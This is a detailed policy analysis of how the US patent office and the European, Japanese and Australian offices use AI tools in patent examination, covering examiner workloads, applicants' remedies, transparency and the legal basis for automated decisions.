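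On October 21, 2026, Graham (2026) reported in *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* that the office was looking at AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task with little direction. Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, said that giving them to examiners could shorten the review process to one year. In August, he had spoken about an "examination-specific AI tool", according to Stanford Law School's *Patent Examiners Lead, Tools Support* (2026). It is unclear whether this was the same system, which steps the agents would handle, and whether they would draft rejections.

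USPTO does not appear to have published any evidence of quality gains before Schindler's remarks. Some of the evidence it promised could hardly have existed yet, because applicants usually have months to answer each office action and a pilot that began in May would have produced very few requests for continued examination by October. In September, Stephens said that the office would make sure its AI was sound before releasing it and that it was watching "adoption metrics and usage all the time". The office had also tracked usage for its older search tools, and the inspector general's 2025 audit found that inadequate.

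This does not prove that USPTO broke its promise. Schindler was talking about what agents could do, and the office may have had internal results or been running a small trial. The 100,000 summaries are harder to reconcile with the promise. Summaries were on the list for narrow pilots in April, and five months later their number equalled nearly a fifth of the new applications the office received in fiscal year 2024. If the pilots had gone well enough for the office to expand the tool early, it had good reason to publish the results.

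The office has been more specific about what it wants from vendors. On December 1, 2026, it requested information on AI that could prepare patent documents for publication (Will, 2026, *USPTO researching AI-driven patent publication modernization*). A wrong symbol in a chemical formula could change what a patent appears to cover, and about 40 percent of applications contain material that needs special processing. The office also asked for monitoring of bias and drift, a change in a model's performance over time. Under the request, USPTO would keep the rights to the data, algorithms and code, which would make it harder for the office to cite a vendor's trade secrets as a reason for withholding details.

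### Heavier workloads and less training

USPTO is adding these tools while it tries to shrink its backlog of unexamined applications, which peaked at about 838,000 in January 2025. In September 2025 it set a goal of fewer than 599,000, without a deadline. According to USPTO (2026), the backlog was down to about 777,000 by early April 2026, and for the first time in nearly a decade, examiners had issued more first office actions that fiscal year than the office had received new applications.

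GAO was less optimistic in its November 2026 report. The backlog fell by about 82,000 between January 2025 and August 2026, and at that pace the office would reach its goal in the second half of 2029. GAO judged the office unlikely to reach it before 2031 unless fewer examiners left. In fiscal year 2020, 2.9 percent of examiners left. Five years later the yearly share had reached 7.6 percent, and it was no lower in August 2026.

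Applicants' average wait for a final decision also grew by 11 percent after January 2025. Part of the increase may come from the office's sensible policy of taking its oldest cases first, which Director John Squires described to Congress in March (Squires 2026). Finishing old cases raises the average wait among finished cases.

GAO's warning about quality is based largely on interviews with the examiners' union, former officials and others, who said that heavier workloads and less training could make examination worse and keep attrition high. A union has its own reasons to oppose heavier workloads, and GAO did not show that AI had led to worse decisions. But the concern is plausible, because the April guardrails depend on examiners having time to disagree with a tool.

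AI could give examiners time to check its work if the office did not raise their workloads in response. Suppose an examiner has 200 hours for 10 applications, or 20 hours each, and a tool saves two hours on each one. The examiner could spend those two hours checking the tool's work. If the office raises the target to 11 applications, the examiner has about 18 hours for each and almost no time for extra checks. USPTO raised workloads without publishing any measurement of how much time its generative tools save. GAO (2025) had already found that the office did not track whether its earlier changes to support examiners had helped.

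Attrition also changes who does the checking. Roughly 720 of the office's 9,500 or so examiners leave each year, a rate of 7.6 percent. Robertson reported that the office planned to hire about 900 in fiscal year 2026 and 1,100 the year after, so most of the new examiners would replace people who had left. They will get less training than earlier recruits did, and they can ask Scout questions they would once have taken to a supervisor. An instant answer may well be better than a guess when the supervisor is busy, but new examiners are also the least likely to notice a wrong answer. A primary examiner still has to sign a junior's office action and could catch the mistake then, but primary examiners also have more applications of their own to examine.

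## How a patent applicant can challenge an AI-assisted decision

A patent applicant who disagrees with an examiner can argue back, pay for more examination, appeal within the patent office and then go to court. These remedies all existed before the office's AI tools, and none depends on whether the examiner used one. The applicant disputes the decision and the reasons for it, which works fairly well against a bad rejection but much less well when a tool causes harm and nobody has to write down a reason.

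### What the examiner has to prove

Under *35 USC 132*, the patent office must tell an applicant why it rejected a claim and supply information and references that help the applicant decide whether to continue. In *In Re Hans Oetiker*, Judge Newman (1992) explained that the examiner has the first burden of proof and must present a prima facie case, which means enough evidence and explanation to justify a rejection if the applicant offers no response. Without one, the applicant is entitled to the patent. If the examiner makes that case, the applicant must answer with arguments or evidence, and the office decides on the whole record which side is more likely to be right. Judge Plager, who agreed with the result, added that the applicant wins if the evidence is evenly balanced and that an examiner "cannot sit mum" while the applicant guesses at an unstated objection.

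A patent examiner's duty to give reasons is limited. In *In Re Jung*, Judge Linn (2011) considered an application for a light sensor. The examiner had rejected it because "controller 340" in an earlier patent seemed to do the same job as a controller in the claim, and had cited the columns and lines describing that part. The applicants argued that the examiner should also have set out an interpretation of the claim and explained away any differences. The court refused to require this. A rejection breaks section 132 only if it is so uninformative that the applicant can't recognise the objection and answer it.

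Reasons that give fair notice can still be wrong or incomplete. In the same case, the office's appeal board had already overturned the rejection of another claim because the examiner had not explained how the earlier controller performed "proportional control".

If a language model drafted a rejection, the text would probably pass the notice test in *Jung*, since models are good at writing orderly prose with a citation for every point. Someone would still have to check that the cited lines support each point. If the examiner doesn't, the applicant has to, and may have to pay a lawyer by the hour to do it.

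### From a reply to the courts

The standard office fees below are from the USPTO (2025) fee schedule. Individuals and small businesses generally pay 40 percent of these fees, and "micro entities", such as inventors with modest incomes and few earlier applications, pay 20 percent. Lawyers' fees are extra and usually much larger.

| Remedy | Legal basis | Standard fee | Typical time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
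| Reply | 35 U.S.C. 132(a) | None in the first three months | Three months to reply, or six with late fees |
| Interview | 37 CFR 1.133 | None | A week or more to arrange |
| Continued examination | 35 U.S.C. 132(b) | $1,500, then $2,860 for each later request | Usually several months |
| Petition | 37 CFR 1.181 | Often none, up to $450 for some kinds | Varies widely |
| Appeal to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board | 35 U.S.C. 134 | $3,440 | 6.6 months once the Board has the case |
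| Appeal to the Federal Circuit | 35 U.S.C. 141 | Court fees | Usually more than a year |
| Civil action | 35 U.S.C. 145 | Court fees and the office's expenses | Often more than a year |

A reply can include amendments, arguments and evidence, such as a statement from an engineer. An interview, usually a phone or video call, is often the quickest way to find out that the examiner has misread something. Interviews are now scarcer. Since October 2025, examiners have received credit for only one in each round of examination, and a supervisor must approve any additional ones, according to Wolf Greenfield's *2025 USPTO Recap* (2025). The applicant can ask during the call whether the examiner relied on an AI summary, though no rule appears to require the examiner to answer.

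After a final rejection, the examiner can refuse to consider further amendments. The applicant can pay for another round of examination, normally with the same examiner, by filing a request for continued examination. A second request costs more than a new application, whose basic filing, search and examination fees total $2,000. These requests have risen sharply, as Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* reported in September 2026, partly because the office has been working through its backlog of new applications. They are therefore a poor measure of whether AI is helping, although the office planned to use them in judging its generative AI pilots. A rise could simply mean that examiners are rejecting more applications because they are reaching more cases.

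A petition deals with procedure, so it can't settle whether an invention is obvious. An applicant might file one if the examiner made a rejection final too early, or perhaps if the examiner left an AI search out of the file. The applicant generally has two months to file, and filing doesn't pause the deadline for replying to the rejection. IPWatchdog's *IP Practice Vlogs* (2023) suggested first contacting the examiner's supervisor, a quality specialist or the office's ombuds, because the official who decides the petition will look favourably on reasonable attempts to resolve the problem. The applicant can also request a corrected office action, with a new deadline, if the first contains a mistake, such as citing the wrong document.

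An applicant can appeal to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board once the examiner has rejected a claim twice. An appeal costs $3,440, made up of $905 for the notice of appeal and $2,535 to send the case to the Board. A hearing costs another $1,460. According to USPTO's *PTAB Appeal Statistics* (2026), the Board took an average of 6.6 months to decide a case after receiving it in March to May 2026, down from 13.5 months a year earlier. That average excludes the months both sides spend writing their arguments.

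From October 2025 to May 2026, the Board decided 3,563 appeals. It reversed the examiner in 31.7 percent and partly reversed in another 7.8 percent, so almost two in five appeals succeeded at least in part. Applicants choose which rejections to appeal, and most never appeal, so these figures don't show how often examiners are wrong. Applicants filed 2,289 appeals in those eight months, or about 3,400 a year, while the office receives more than half a million new applications a year.

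An applicant who loses at the Board can appeal to the Federal Circuit, the court that hears patent appeals. The court relies on the record made at the patent office. It does not defer to the Board's legal conclusions, but it accepts the Board's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. Sterne Kessler's *2025 Federal Circuit IP Appeals Data and Trends* found that the court affirmed in 70 percent of the appeals it heard from the office, the district courts and the International Trade Commission.

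The alternative is a civil action against the office in federal court in Virginia. The applicant can introduce new evidence but must pay the office's expenses, even after winning. An inventor without a lawyer may find this very difficult. Stanley Sansone applied for a patent on a wearable thermal device in January 2019 and later sued the office without a lawyer. The court dismissed his case, and the Federal Circuit affirmed the dismissal in June 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *CAFC Affirms Dismissal of Pro Se Inventor’s Suit Against USPTO* (2026).

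### A rejection built from a ranked list

Suppose the lure's inventor has narrowed the claim to get around the 1987 patent. It now covers a lure whose transmitter saves battery by staying off until water closes a switch. The examiner pastes the abstract into Similarity Search. The 1987 lure comes first on the list, and a patent for an alarm that radios a parent when a baby's nappy is wet comes sixth. The examiner rejects the claim as obvious, writing that both documents describe radio devices used around moisture and that a designer would have combined them.

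The inventor could answer in three steps:

1. **Read the cited passages.** The nappy alarm's transmitter is always on, and moisture only changes the message. Neither document describes a transmitter that water switches on, so the examiner has to explain what fills the gap.
2. **Ask whether the document is relevant.** It must come from the inventor's own field or be reasonably pertinent to the problem the inventor faced, which here is saving a battery.
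3. **Look for a reason to combine.** Something other than the inventor's own application has to explain why a designer would have put the two together.

*Oetiker* is a good model for the last two steps. Hans Oetiker had improved a metal hose clamp by adding a hook, and the examiner combined Oetiker's earlier clamp patent with a patent for a plastic hook used in clothing. The Board reasoned that both involved a hooking problem. The court reversed because nobody had shown that a person trying to fasten a hose clamp would look to garment fasteners.

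The search tool makes this mistake easier to make. The nappy alarm ranked sixth because its text resembled the inventor's abstract, and that ranking isn't evidence that a lure designer in the past would have thought of it. An examiner may search with the invention in mind, since there is hardly any other way to do it. But, as Newman wrote, the reason for combining documents "can not come from the applicant's invention itself".

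The argument is harder to win today than it was in 1992. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a rigid search for a written suggestion to combine and allowed examiners to rely on common sense and ordinary creativity, as long as they explain their reasoning. The argument also depends on the facts. If the patent in sixth place had been for a life-jacket beacon that switches on in water, the rejection would probably stand, because a designer trying to save battery power in a floating device might well look at such beacons.

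OBWB reported an apparent surge in obviousness rejections that rely on five or more documents, and suspected that some examiners were picking and combining documents from the ranked list. The firm called its evidence anecdotal. Citing many documents does not by itself make a rejection wrong, but each extra document needs its own explanation, so applicants have more explanations to check for gaps.

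If the examiner isn't persuaded, an inventor who qualifies as a micro entity can pay $300 for a first round of continued examination or $688 for an appeal. The appeal is probably the better choice when the inventor and examiner understand each other but still disagree about the nappy alarm. Continued examination makes more sense if a small amendment would solve the problem.

### What the applicant can see

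The lure's inventor could make most of that argument from the office action alone. The search history adds the examiner's query and its results. For design patents, Crowell & Moring's *AI Innovation* (2025) reported that the patent office also sends applicants the details of DesignVision searches.

Some documents that the automated search found in the ASAP! pilot may not appear on the front of the patent. Examiners had to list a document on the official citation form only if they relied on it in a rejection, as Foley & Lardner (2025) explained. The others would appear on the patent only if the examiner formally cited them or the applicant submitted them separately. A rival would have to open the application's file to learn that the software had found them.

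Applicants generally can't see the scores behind a ranking or the documents that just missed the list. They also have no routine way to see the prompts an examiner typed into a generative tool or the AI summary of their application, or to find out whether a model drafted part of the office action. They could file a freedom-of-information request for Scout's audit trail, but the answer might arrive after their deadline to reply to the office action, and the office could withhold some of the material as internal deliberation.

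### When there are no reasons to contest

When a rejection gives full reasons, an office has a good argument that it need not disclose any of this, because the applicant can contest those reasons whatever software the examiner used. Disclosure might even encourage applicants to complain about the tool instead of answering the rejection.

It is weaker when an applicant has trouble working out what went wrong. If an AI summary left out the lure application's definition of "transmitter", the inventor would see only that the examiner had read the word oddly, and might spend a round arguing about the prior art. An inventor who knew about the summary might see that it would be quicker to point the examiner to the definition. Disclosure also helps people find patterns across rejections. OBWB had to rely on anecdotes about five-document rejections partly because outsiders can't easily tell which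 rejections involved which tools.

The argument fails for errors that never produce a reason:

| Possible error | What the applicant would notice | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cited document lacks part of the claim | A mismatch between the office action and the document | Reply, then appeal |
| The examiner combines unrelated documents | A weak reason for combining them | Reply, then appeal |
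| The office action contains an invented quotation | The words are not in the document | Corrected office action or reply |
| A summary omits a definition | An odd reading of the claim | Interview or reply |
| The examiner does not record an AI search | Possibly nothing | Supervisor or petition |
| A wrong C* label sends the case to the wrong examiner | Possibly an examiner who misunderstands the technology | No dedicated remedy, but the applicant can ask the supervisor |
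| The wrong label gives the examiner too few hours | Usually nothing | None directly |
| The search misses a decisive document | A patent | A rival must challenge the patent |

If the software mislabeled the lure application, so that the examiner got the 16.6 hours for a fishing lure instead of the 27.7 in GAO's satellite example, the examiner had 40 percent less time than the job should have had. No office action would mention the lost time. The applicant could appeal a poor rejection that resulted, but the Board would consider only whether the rejection was right, and the same software could mislabel the next application.

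A missed document is worse in one respect, because the applicant has no reason to complain about getting a patent, and the people the patent harms may not hear of it until its owner threatens to sue them.

### What rivals can do about a wrongly granted patent

Before the patent office grants a patent, anyone can send it documents relevant to the application during a limited period after the application is published. The document fee is $195, or $78 for a small business. This is by far the cheapest option, but a rival has to be watching the right applications to use it in time.

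Challenging a patent costs much more after it is granted. A rival can request reexamination, in which the office reviews the patent against earlier patents and publications. A short request costs $6,775 and a longer one $13,545. A small business pays $2,710 or $5,418. The office begins only if the request raises a substantial new question about whether the invention deserved a patent. A rival who found the 1987 lure would have a good chance of meeting that test if no examiner had considered the lure.

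The rival can also ask the Board for a trial. Post-grant review is available for nine months after the grant and allows almost any legal objection. Inter partes review usually comes later and covers only novelty and obviousness, based on patents and printed publications. If the case goes ahead, the basic fees total $59,375 for post-grant review and $51,875 for inter partes review, with no discount for small businesses. USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics* (2026) counted just 395 petitions for the two procedures between October 2025 and June 2026.

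The office can refuse to start either kind of trial. It accepted 68 percent of petitions in fiscal year 2024 and 42 percent in fiscal year 2026 to date, according to Fish & Richardson's *Post-Grant Report*. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%* (2026) reported that Director John Squires took over all decisions on whether to begin an inter partes review in October 2025.

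The acceptance rate has since recovered somewhat, to 54 percent in July and August 2026 (Unified Patents, 2026). Unified Patents also noted that the White House was reviewing stricter rules the office proposed in October 2025.

In *USPTO's Patent Policy Shift*, the software industry group BSA accused the office of refusing to correct its own examination errors. BSA's members have an interest in cancelling patents that others could use against them, and patent owners can fairly complain about having to defend the same patent repeatedly. But if AI search misses documents while examiners are under more pressure, later challenges become more important, and the office has made them harder to bring.

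AI search records could also complicate these challenges. When a rival relies on a document that the office has already considered, the office can refuse a trial unless the rival shows that the examiner made a serious mistake. Foley & Lardner's *Navigating IPR Discretionary Denial White Waters with Examiner Error* describes challengers who pointed to a quick allowance as evidence of a cursory examination. Suppose the 1987 patent was eighth in the examiner's recorded results and the examiner never mentioned it. The owner of the challenged patent could argue that the examiner had read and dismissed it, while the rival could argue that nobody had opened it. The office could make such disputes much easier to settle by recording which results the examiner opened.

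A company that the patent owner sues can also argue in court that the patent is invalid. It must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than an examiner must meet to reject an application.

### The Sensitive Application Warning System

The USPTO has previously hidden a process that affected applications. The Sensitive Application Warning System, or SAWS, began in 1994 and was not an AI system. Examiners flagged applications that might lead to a patent on a sensitive subject, so that senior officials would know before the office granted the patent. An examiner had to write a memo to those officials before allowing a flagged application, according to Mondaq's *USPTO Retires SAWS*. World IP Review's *USPTO ends controversial SAWS programme* reported that three to nine examiners assessed each flagged application, compared with the usual one or two.

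A leaked memo revealed the programme in 2006, but few people knew how it worked until two patent lawyers, Kate Gaudry and Thomas Franklin, obtained documents under freedom-of-information law. They published their first article on December 3, 2014. Chung (2015) reported in *U.S. ends program flagging 'sensitive' patent requests* that the documents covered specific examples, such as a suicide machine and race-based diagnostics, and broad categories, such as smartphones and anything "pioneering". Applicants had no right to know that an examiner had flagged their case. The lawyers said a flag could cause long delays and refusals.

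The office denied that the programme was secret and described it as an extra quality check that held applications to the same legal standards. It closed SAWS in March 2015, less than three months after the article. USPTO's *Sensitive Application Warning System* (2015) said that the programme had provided "minimal benefit" and typically covered around 0.04 percent of pending applications. The office promised to tell the public in advance about any similar programmes it developed under its new quality initiative. That promise was fairly narrow and would not obviously have covered software that labels applications for routing.

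Two inventors, Paul Morinville and Gilbert Hyatt, sued in June 2019. They relied mainly on the Privacy Act, which gives individuals rights over some records federal agencies keep about them. USPTO (2019) replied that the flags were not records about an individual and that leaving them out of the files had not caused an adverse decision. In February 2020 the court let most of the case continue, Law360 reported, but it did not decide that SAWS had been unlawful.

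The case was still going in 2026. Hyatt asked to reopen evidence-gathering, and the office denied that a recent quality study of large patent families had revived SAWS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Office Says Quality-Control Measures Aren’t Weaponization* (2026). In March a magistrate judge allowed more evidence-gathering because a Justice Department letter had accused the office of restarting an "illegal" programme. The judge warned that the letter's "sensationalized characterizations" might be inaccurate, according to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Office Ordered to Give More Details on ‘Illegal’ Program* (2026).

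SAWS is only a partial analogy for AI tools. It deliberately flagged a tiny share of applications for extra scrutiny, whereas the C* software labels nearly all of them. But an applicant with a wrong label faces much the same difficulty as one with a SAWS flag, because neither the label nor the flag comes with reasons the applicant can answer. The Privacy Act may not help much either, since companies have no rights under it.

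### Whether a person has to examine the application

The patent statute does not directly address whether software could examine an application. Section 131 requires the director to "cause an examination to be made" but does not specify who or what must do it. By contrast, section 6 requires the Board's judges to be "persons of competent legal knowledge and scientific ability". Someone defending automated examination could argue that if Congress had wanted to require human examiners, it would have said so, as it did for the Board's judges.

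There is a decent argument that the law requires a human examiner to make the decision. Section 134 lets applicants appeal from "the decision of the primary examiner", which assumes that an examiner has made one. In his *Oetiker* opinion, Judge Plager described the head of the office as acting "through the examining officials". That opinion was a 1992 concurrence, though, and the case did not raise the question of software.

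A rejection that took effect without any official adopting it would be hard to reconcile with section 134. The statute gives applicants much less help when an official adopts a draft after a glance, because it doesn't specify how carefully the official must review it. Wolf Greenfield reported that supervisors must now review all office actions, even those of experienced examiners. This makes a second person responsible, but a supervisor with a long queue could also approve a draft too quickly. The patent office's promise that examiners will remain the authors of record is a policy, which a later director could change more easily than a statute.

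No published decision appears to involve an applicant contesting the patent office's use of AI. Generative tools are new, and a dispute can take years to reach a court. An applicant would also struggle to get the evidence. Since *United States v. Morgan* (1941), courts have rarely let people question officials about how they reached a decision. It is unclear whether that limit would also apply to a log of what an examiner asked a model and how long the examiner spent on the answer.

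Even with the log, the applicant would need to show that the use of AI affected the result, because courts generally disregard procedural errors that did not. An applicant who can show that the rejection was wrong has little need to mention AI. If the rejection was right, a court would probably uphold it even if a model wrote all of it and the examiner only signed it.

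## What other patent offices publish

Like the USPTO, the European Patent Office (EPO) and the Japan Patent Office promise that people will make the final decisions. Australian law lets a computer program make them. Of these offices, the EPO seems to have told the public the most about its tools, including a few figures on how well they work.

This comparison leaves out the UK Intellectual Property Office because judging its practice would require the office's own records. *Use of AI tools at the UKIPO, EPO and USPTO*, an article by the law firm D Young & Co, reported that all three offices stress human judgement, but that is too little to base a comparison on.

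### The European office's tools

The EPO is an international body set up by a treaty, the European Patent Convention, and is not part of the European Union. Its examiners work in divisions of three. The EPO's quality report for 2025 and EPO's *Key achievements*, part of its annual review, describe software at almost every step:

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
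| Classification | Suggests codes and explains them | Classify just over half of the documents themselves |
| Routing | Sends the application to a technical area and does part of the check that it belongs there | Do the rest of the check |
| First search | Lists documents that may be relevant | Carry out the full search |
| Reading the file | Summarises the application and compares it with earlier documents (pilot) | Verify the output |
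| Writing to the applicant | Helps draft communications, reusing notes from the search (pilot) | Remain responsible for the text |
| Hearings | Transcribes the hearing and drafts the minutes | Revise and sign the minutes |
| Missed deadlines | Sends most notices that an application is "deemed withdrawn" | Handle the exceptions |

The EPO's routing step can go wrong in much the same way as the USPTO's C* label. Since 2025, software has also done part of the check meant to catch misrouted applications. But the EPO described the process in a public report, whereas the USPTO chose to keep the audience for its classification tool small.

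In September 2025 the EPO began giving classifiers a plain-language reason for each suggested code, along with the passages that support the suggestion. A classifier might see that the software had suggested a code for phone apps because of a paragraph about an app that the inventor never claimed. This should help classifiers spot some mistakes more quickly, though a well-written reason may also make a wrong code look right.

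The first-search tool, PreSearch, reached an accuracy of about 72 percent "at 80 viewed documents", according to *Key achievements*. The EPO does not define accuracy there. If it means that 72 percent of the documents examiners cited were among the first 80 results, examiners had to find the other 28 percent some other way. The measure would also leave out any document that neither the software nor the examiner found. The accuracy figure is still more useful than the USPTO's usage figures, because it should fall if a new version of the tool is worse.

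The EPO also publishes results from internal audits. A unit separate from the examiners reviews a random sample of searches and proposed patents before they leave the office. In 2025, auditors found no problem that could affect a patent's validity in 94 percent of the searches and 88.8 percent of the proposed patents, both slightly better than the year before. These figures can't show what AI contributed, since the office also expanded its training that year. Separate audit results for files in which examiners used a particular tool would be much more informative.

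### What the promise of human decisions covers

The EPO (2025) adopted an AI policy in February 2025 under which people make the final decisions and remain accountable for them. Staff should verify AI output independently wherever possible and never use it unmodified in the office's papers or publications. The office also commits not to use incorrect AI output as a defence against liability. However, according to the policy, AI could "potentially automate considerable parts of the search".

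The EPO does not consider itself bound by the European Union's AI Act, because the treaty gives it administrative autonomy. But its policy sorts systems by risk, much as the Act does. High-risk systems need testing, logs, technical documentation and human oversight. The policy's list of high-risk areas includes recruitment, staff benefits, disciplinary investigations and exams, but not patent examination. Software that marked the qualifying exam for European patent attorneys would therefore count as high-risk, while software that helped an examiner refuse a patent would normally need only the general risk assessment. The AI Act's list doesn't mention patents either.

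The policy also requires some AI-generated content to be identifiable, but this requirement seems aimed mainly at deepfakes. It is unclear whether an applicant would learn that a model had drafted an examiner's letter.

The EPO's president approved the policy and must approve any change to it, so a later president could weaken it. The policy has at least become easier to find. Marks & Clerk's *2026 EPO Guidelines* notes that the EPO's 2026 examination guidelines link to it.

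Whether people take all the final decisions is open to dispute. The EPO Staff Committee's *AI and Quality*, a set of slides from June 2025, objected that software already makes decisions on loss of rights when an applicant doesn't pay a fee. The office's own report confirms that it has automated most of the notices sent in such cases. It is less clear that these notices are legally decisions, because under the Convention the missed deadline itself ends the application and the notice only records this. An applicant who thinks the notice is wrong has two months to ask for a decision under Rule 112 of the Convention's regulations. The office must then either accept that it made a mistake or issue a decision that the applicant can appeal.

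This is human review rather than human approval. It probably works quite well here because the applicant gets a notice and usually knows whether the payment went out on time. An applicant whose file has gone to the wrong team gets no notice and usually doesn't know about the mistake.

### Staff criticism

The staff committee is more worried about the steps before the final decision. Its slides describe AI-autoclose, which the EPO has used since June 2024 in technical areas where it considers the model good enough. The procedure applies to documents already classified by another patent office or by someone without authority to settle the codes. If the model suggests the same codes and other conditions are met, the system closes the task without an authorised classifier looking at the document.

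Agreement between two sources is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. A model trained on another office's codes may repeat that office's errors. The other office may also have used software to assign its codes, so a match could be between the outputs of two programs.

The committee polled the EPO's classification experts in early 2025 and got 247 replies. Of these, 67.6 percent were dissatisfied with the quality of autoclose, 13.4 percent were satisfied and 19 percent did not know that the procedure existed. The committee opposes the scheme and unhappy experts may have been more likely to reply, so the poll can't establish how accurate the codes are. But it is a bad sign that 47 experts had not heard of a procedure that closes classification tasks without them. By the committee's account, a vice-president told a meeting that "where AI is right, it is always right" and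 that people still did the work wherever AI fell short of the required standard.

The EPO wants 90 percent of classification tasks to need no human classification by 2028. In 2025, the share was 46 to 47 percent. In June 2025, staff voted by 638 to 32, with 23 abstentions, for a resolution asking the office to revise that target. They also wanted it to disclose where it uses AI, and with which models and training data. *EPO Examiners Point Out to the Heads of Delegations in the Administrative Council* (Schestowitz, 2025) reproduces the resolution. The office could meet the target by closing more tasks automatically even if the classification codes became less accurate, so the target needs a published error rate alongside it.

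A year later, the EPO Central Staff Committee's *Which strategy is needed for the European Patent Organisation?* (2026) repeated that the policy draws no boundary between assistance and decision-making. The committee also wrote that it had heard the IT department was designing prompts to automate the whole granting process. That is hearsay, and the committee was in a long dispute with management over other matters, with strikes under way. Its argument about intermediate steps is stronger and doesn't depend on the rumour. An examiner who signs a decision based on a list that software selected and a summary that it wrote makes the final decision, but may have little influence on what went into it.

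According to epi Information's *Searching for prior art in the age of AI*, the examiner at the EPO always decides which documents are relevant, and another group of examiners checks every search report before it goes out. These reviewers can catch a cited document that doesn't support the objection, but they are much less likely to notice that a relevant one is missing.

In the office's latest user satisfaction survey, 80 percent of respondents rated its searches good or very good, and 79 percent said the same of its examination. Some practitioners are tired of slogans such as "human-centric", though. *Will the “Human in the Loop” please stand up?*, an account of an EPO event in 2026, joked about how often speakers used the phrase.

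### AI-drafted minutes of hearings

Parties can argue their case at a hearing, called oral proceedings, before the EPO refuses an application or rules on a challenge to a patent. In May 2025 the office began recording some videoconference hearings so that software could help write the minutes. One AI tool transcribes the recording. The division's second member uses another to draft the minutes and revises the draft before the division finalises it, according to the EPO's *Use of AI to support minute-taking in examination and opposition oral proceedings*.

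The EPO's pilot of AI-assisted minute-taking covered about 150 hearings in 2025 and saved an estimated 15 days of examiners' time, or less than an hour per hearing. The EPO reported that the minutes were more consistent and better structured, and that minute-takers could pay more attention to the discussion. It planned to use the tools in all examination and opposition hearings during 2026, and has since added hearings on unitary patents, which cover many EU countries at once (*AI-assisted minute-taking extended to Unitary Patent oral proceedings*).

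The president of the European Patent Office (EPO) introduced the recordings through the *Decision of the President of the European Patent Office* (2025). The EPO's *Can I refuse to let the oral proceedings be audio recorded?* explains that the office does not need the parties' agreement. The parties may not make their own recording. Under the *Notice of the European Patent Office dated 7 April 2025* (2025), the office keeps the recording and transcript out of the file and deletes both once it has sent the parties the minutes.

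A party can ask the division to correct the minutes, but the office may have destroyed the recording of the hearing by the time the party has read them. Suppose the lure inventor's lawyer says at the hearing that "transmitter" includes a passive tag with no battery, and the minutes record the opposite. The lawyer would have only notes and memory to rely on. Parties had no better evidence before the office recorded hearings, but the office could now keep the full recording for a month or two and let the division listen again if someone asked for a correction. That would settle many disputes without giving anyone outside the office a copy.

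### Japan's timetable

The Japan Patent Office (JPO) publishes its plans for AI tools several years ahead. Its *Action Plan for Utilization of AI technology (Rev.2025)* (2025) is a timetable of seven projects for fiscal years 2022 to 2026. One covers patent classification, two cover searches for prior art, and four cover trademarks and designs. For each project, the timetable gives the years when the office expects to run a small trial, called a proof of concept, and the years when it expects to develop the tool. The JPO warns that the dates are rough and may change.

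A timetable gives applicants advance notice of a tool, but it is not a full rollout record because it doesn't include which examiners use the tool or under what rules. If the USPTO had published a timetable for Scout, outsiders would not have had to piece together its release from conference remarks.

The timetable does not make clear what the trials measured. When the JPO announced the previous version, *Action Plan for Utilization of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technology (Rev.2024)* (2024), it said it had considered the results of earlier work. Applicants would learn much more about the tools from those results than from the dates.

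In 2026 the JPO also adopted general rules for AI in examination. Officials must verify AI-generated material and remain responsible for decisions to grant rights, according to Sekiguchi's *Japan patent office sets AI rules for patent, trademark examinations* (July 2026). *Japan unveils “JPO AI Vision” to guide AI use across its operations* (Asia IP, 2026) reports that the office plans to assess risks before it deploys a tool and to disclose information about processes that use AI "where necessary and feasible". The office could use that condition to justify withholding not only a fraud-detection threshold but also the name of an ordinary search tool.

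### Australia's law on computer decisions

Section 223A of Australia's Patents Act 1990 lets the Commissioner of Patents use computer programs, under the commissioner's control, to make decisions that the Act assigns to the commissioner. The American patent statute leaves open whether programs may make such decisions. Patentology (2018), a blog on Australian patent law, reported that a 2018 act added provisions almost identical to section 223A to Australia's laws on trade marks, designs and plant breeders' rights.

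Nothing in the section limits programs to simple matters, such as whether a fee arrived on time, so in principle a program could also refuse a patent. The law treats the program's decision as the commissioner's own. An applicant therefore can't overturn a decision just by showing that no person made it, but does have an official to hold responsible.

If a program refused an extension of time because it had misread a date, an official could replace the decision with the right one, which is much cheaper than an appeal. Patentology explained that the applicant could also go to a tribunal, on the same terms as for a decision by a person. That tribunal was the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in 2018, and the Administrative Review Tribunal took over its work in October 2024.

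An applicant can't tell from a general power of this kind whether a program decided a particular case, or how far IP Australia, which runs the system, relies on programs today. But openly allowing programs to decide is more honest than requiring an official to sign hundreds of outputs without time to read them. The disadvantage is that a wrong decision takes effect immediately, while an official who had to approve it might have stopped it.

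### What the USPTO could adopt

The USPTO could copy most of the European and Japanese practices without a new law. It already publishes memos, slides and a privacy assessment, and the patent statute makes it responsible for giving the public information about patents. It could publish a yearly description of the tools it uses at each step, a timetable for new ones, an accuracy figure for Similarity Search and the share of C* labels that no person checks. It could also have the software show the examiner an explanation for each star and put that explanation in the application's file.

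The office could probably automate notices of abandonment too. Under section 133 of the statute, an application counts as abandoned when the applicant fails to reply in time, so the notice would record a missed deadline, as it does in Europe. An applicant who had replied on time could petition the office to withdraw the notice. Recording interviews between examiners and applicants would be a bigger change, but the office could probably make it using its power to set rules for its own proceedings.

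The USPTO would almost certainly need legislation to follow the Australian model and let software reject applications, because the American statute assumes that a primary examiner makes the decision. Congress would also have to legislate if it wanted to prevent a later director from withdrawing duties to publish the office's use of AI or to use human examiners. If Congress authorised computer decisions, it could limit them to questions with a clear answer, such as whether a fee arrived on time, and require the office to tell applicants when a program had made the decision.

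## United States federal rules: inventories and high-impact AI

Like nearly every federal agency, USPTO must list its AI uses in a yearly public inventory and apply extra safeguards to any use it classifies as high-impact.

### Where the duties come from

President Trump created the AI inventory in December 2020 with Executive Order 13960, and Congress wrote it into law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Agency Inventories and Artificial Intelligence Use Cases*, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, must require each agency to keep an inventory for five years. That requirement expires in early 2028. After that, the inventory would depend mainly on the executive order, which any president can revoke.

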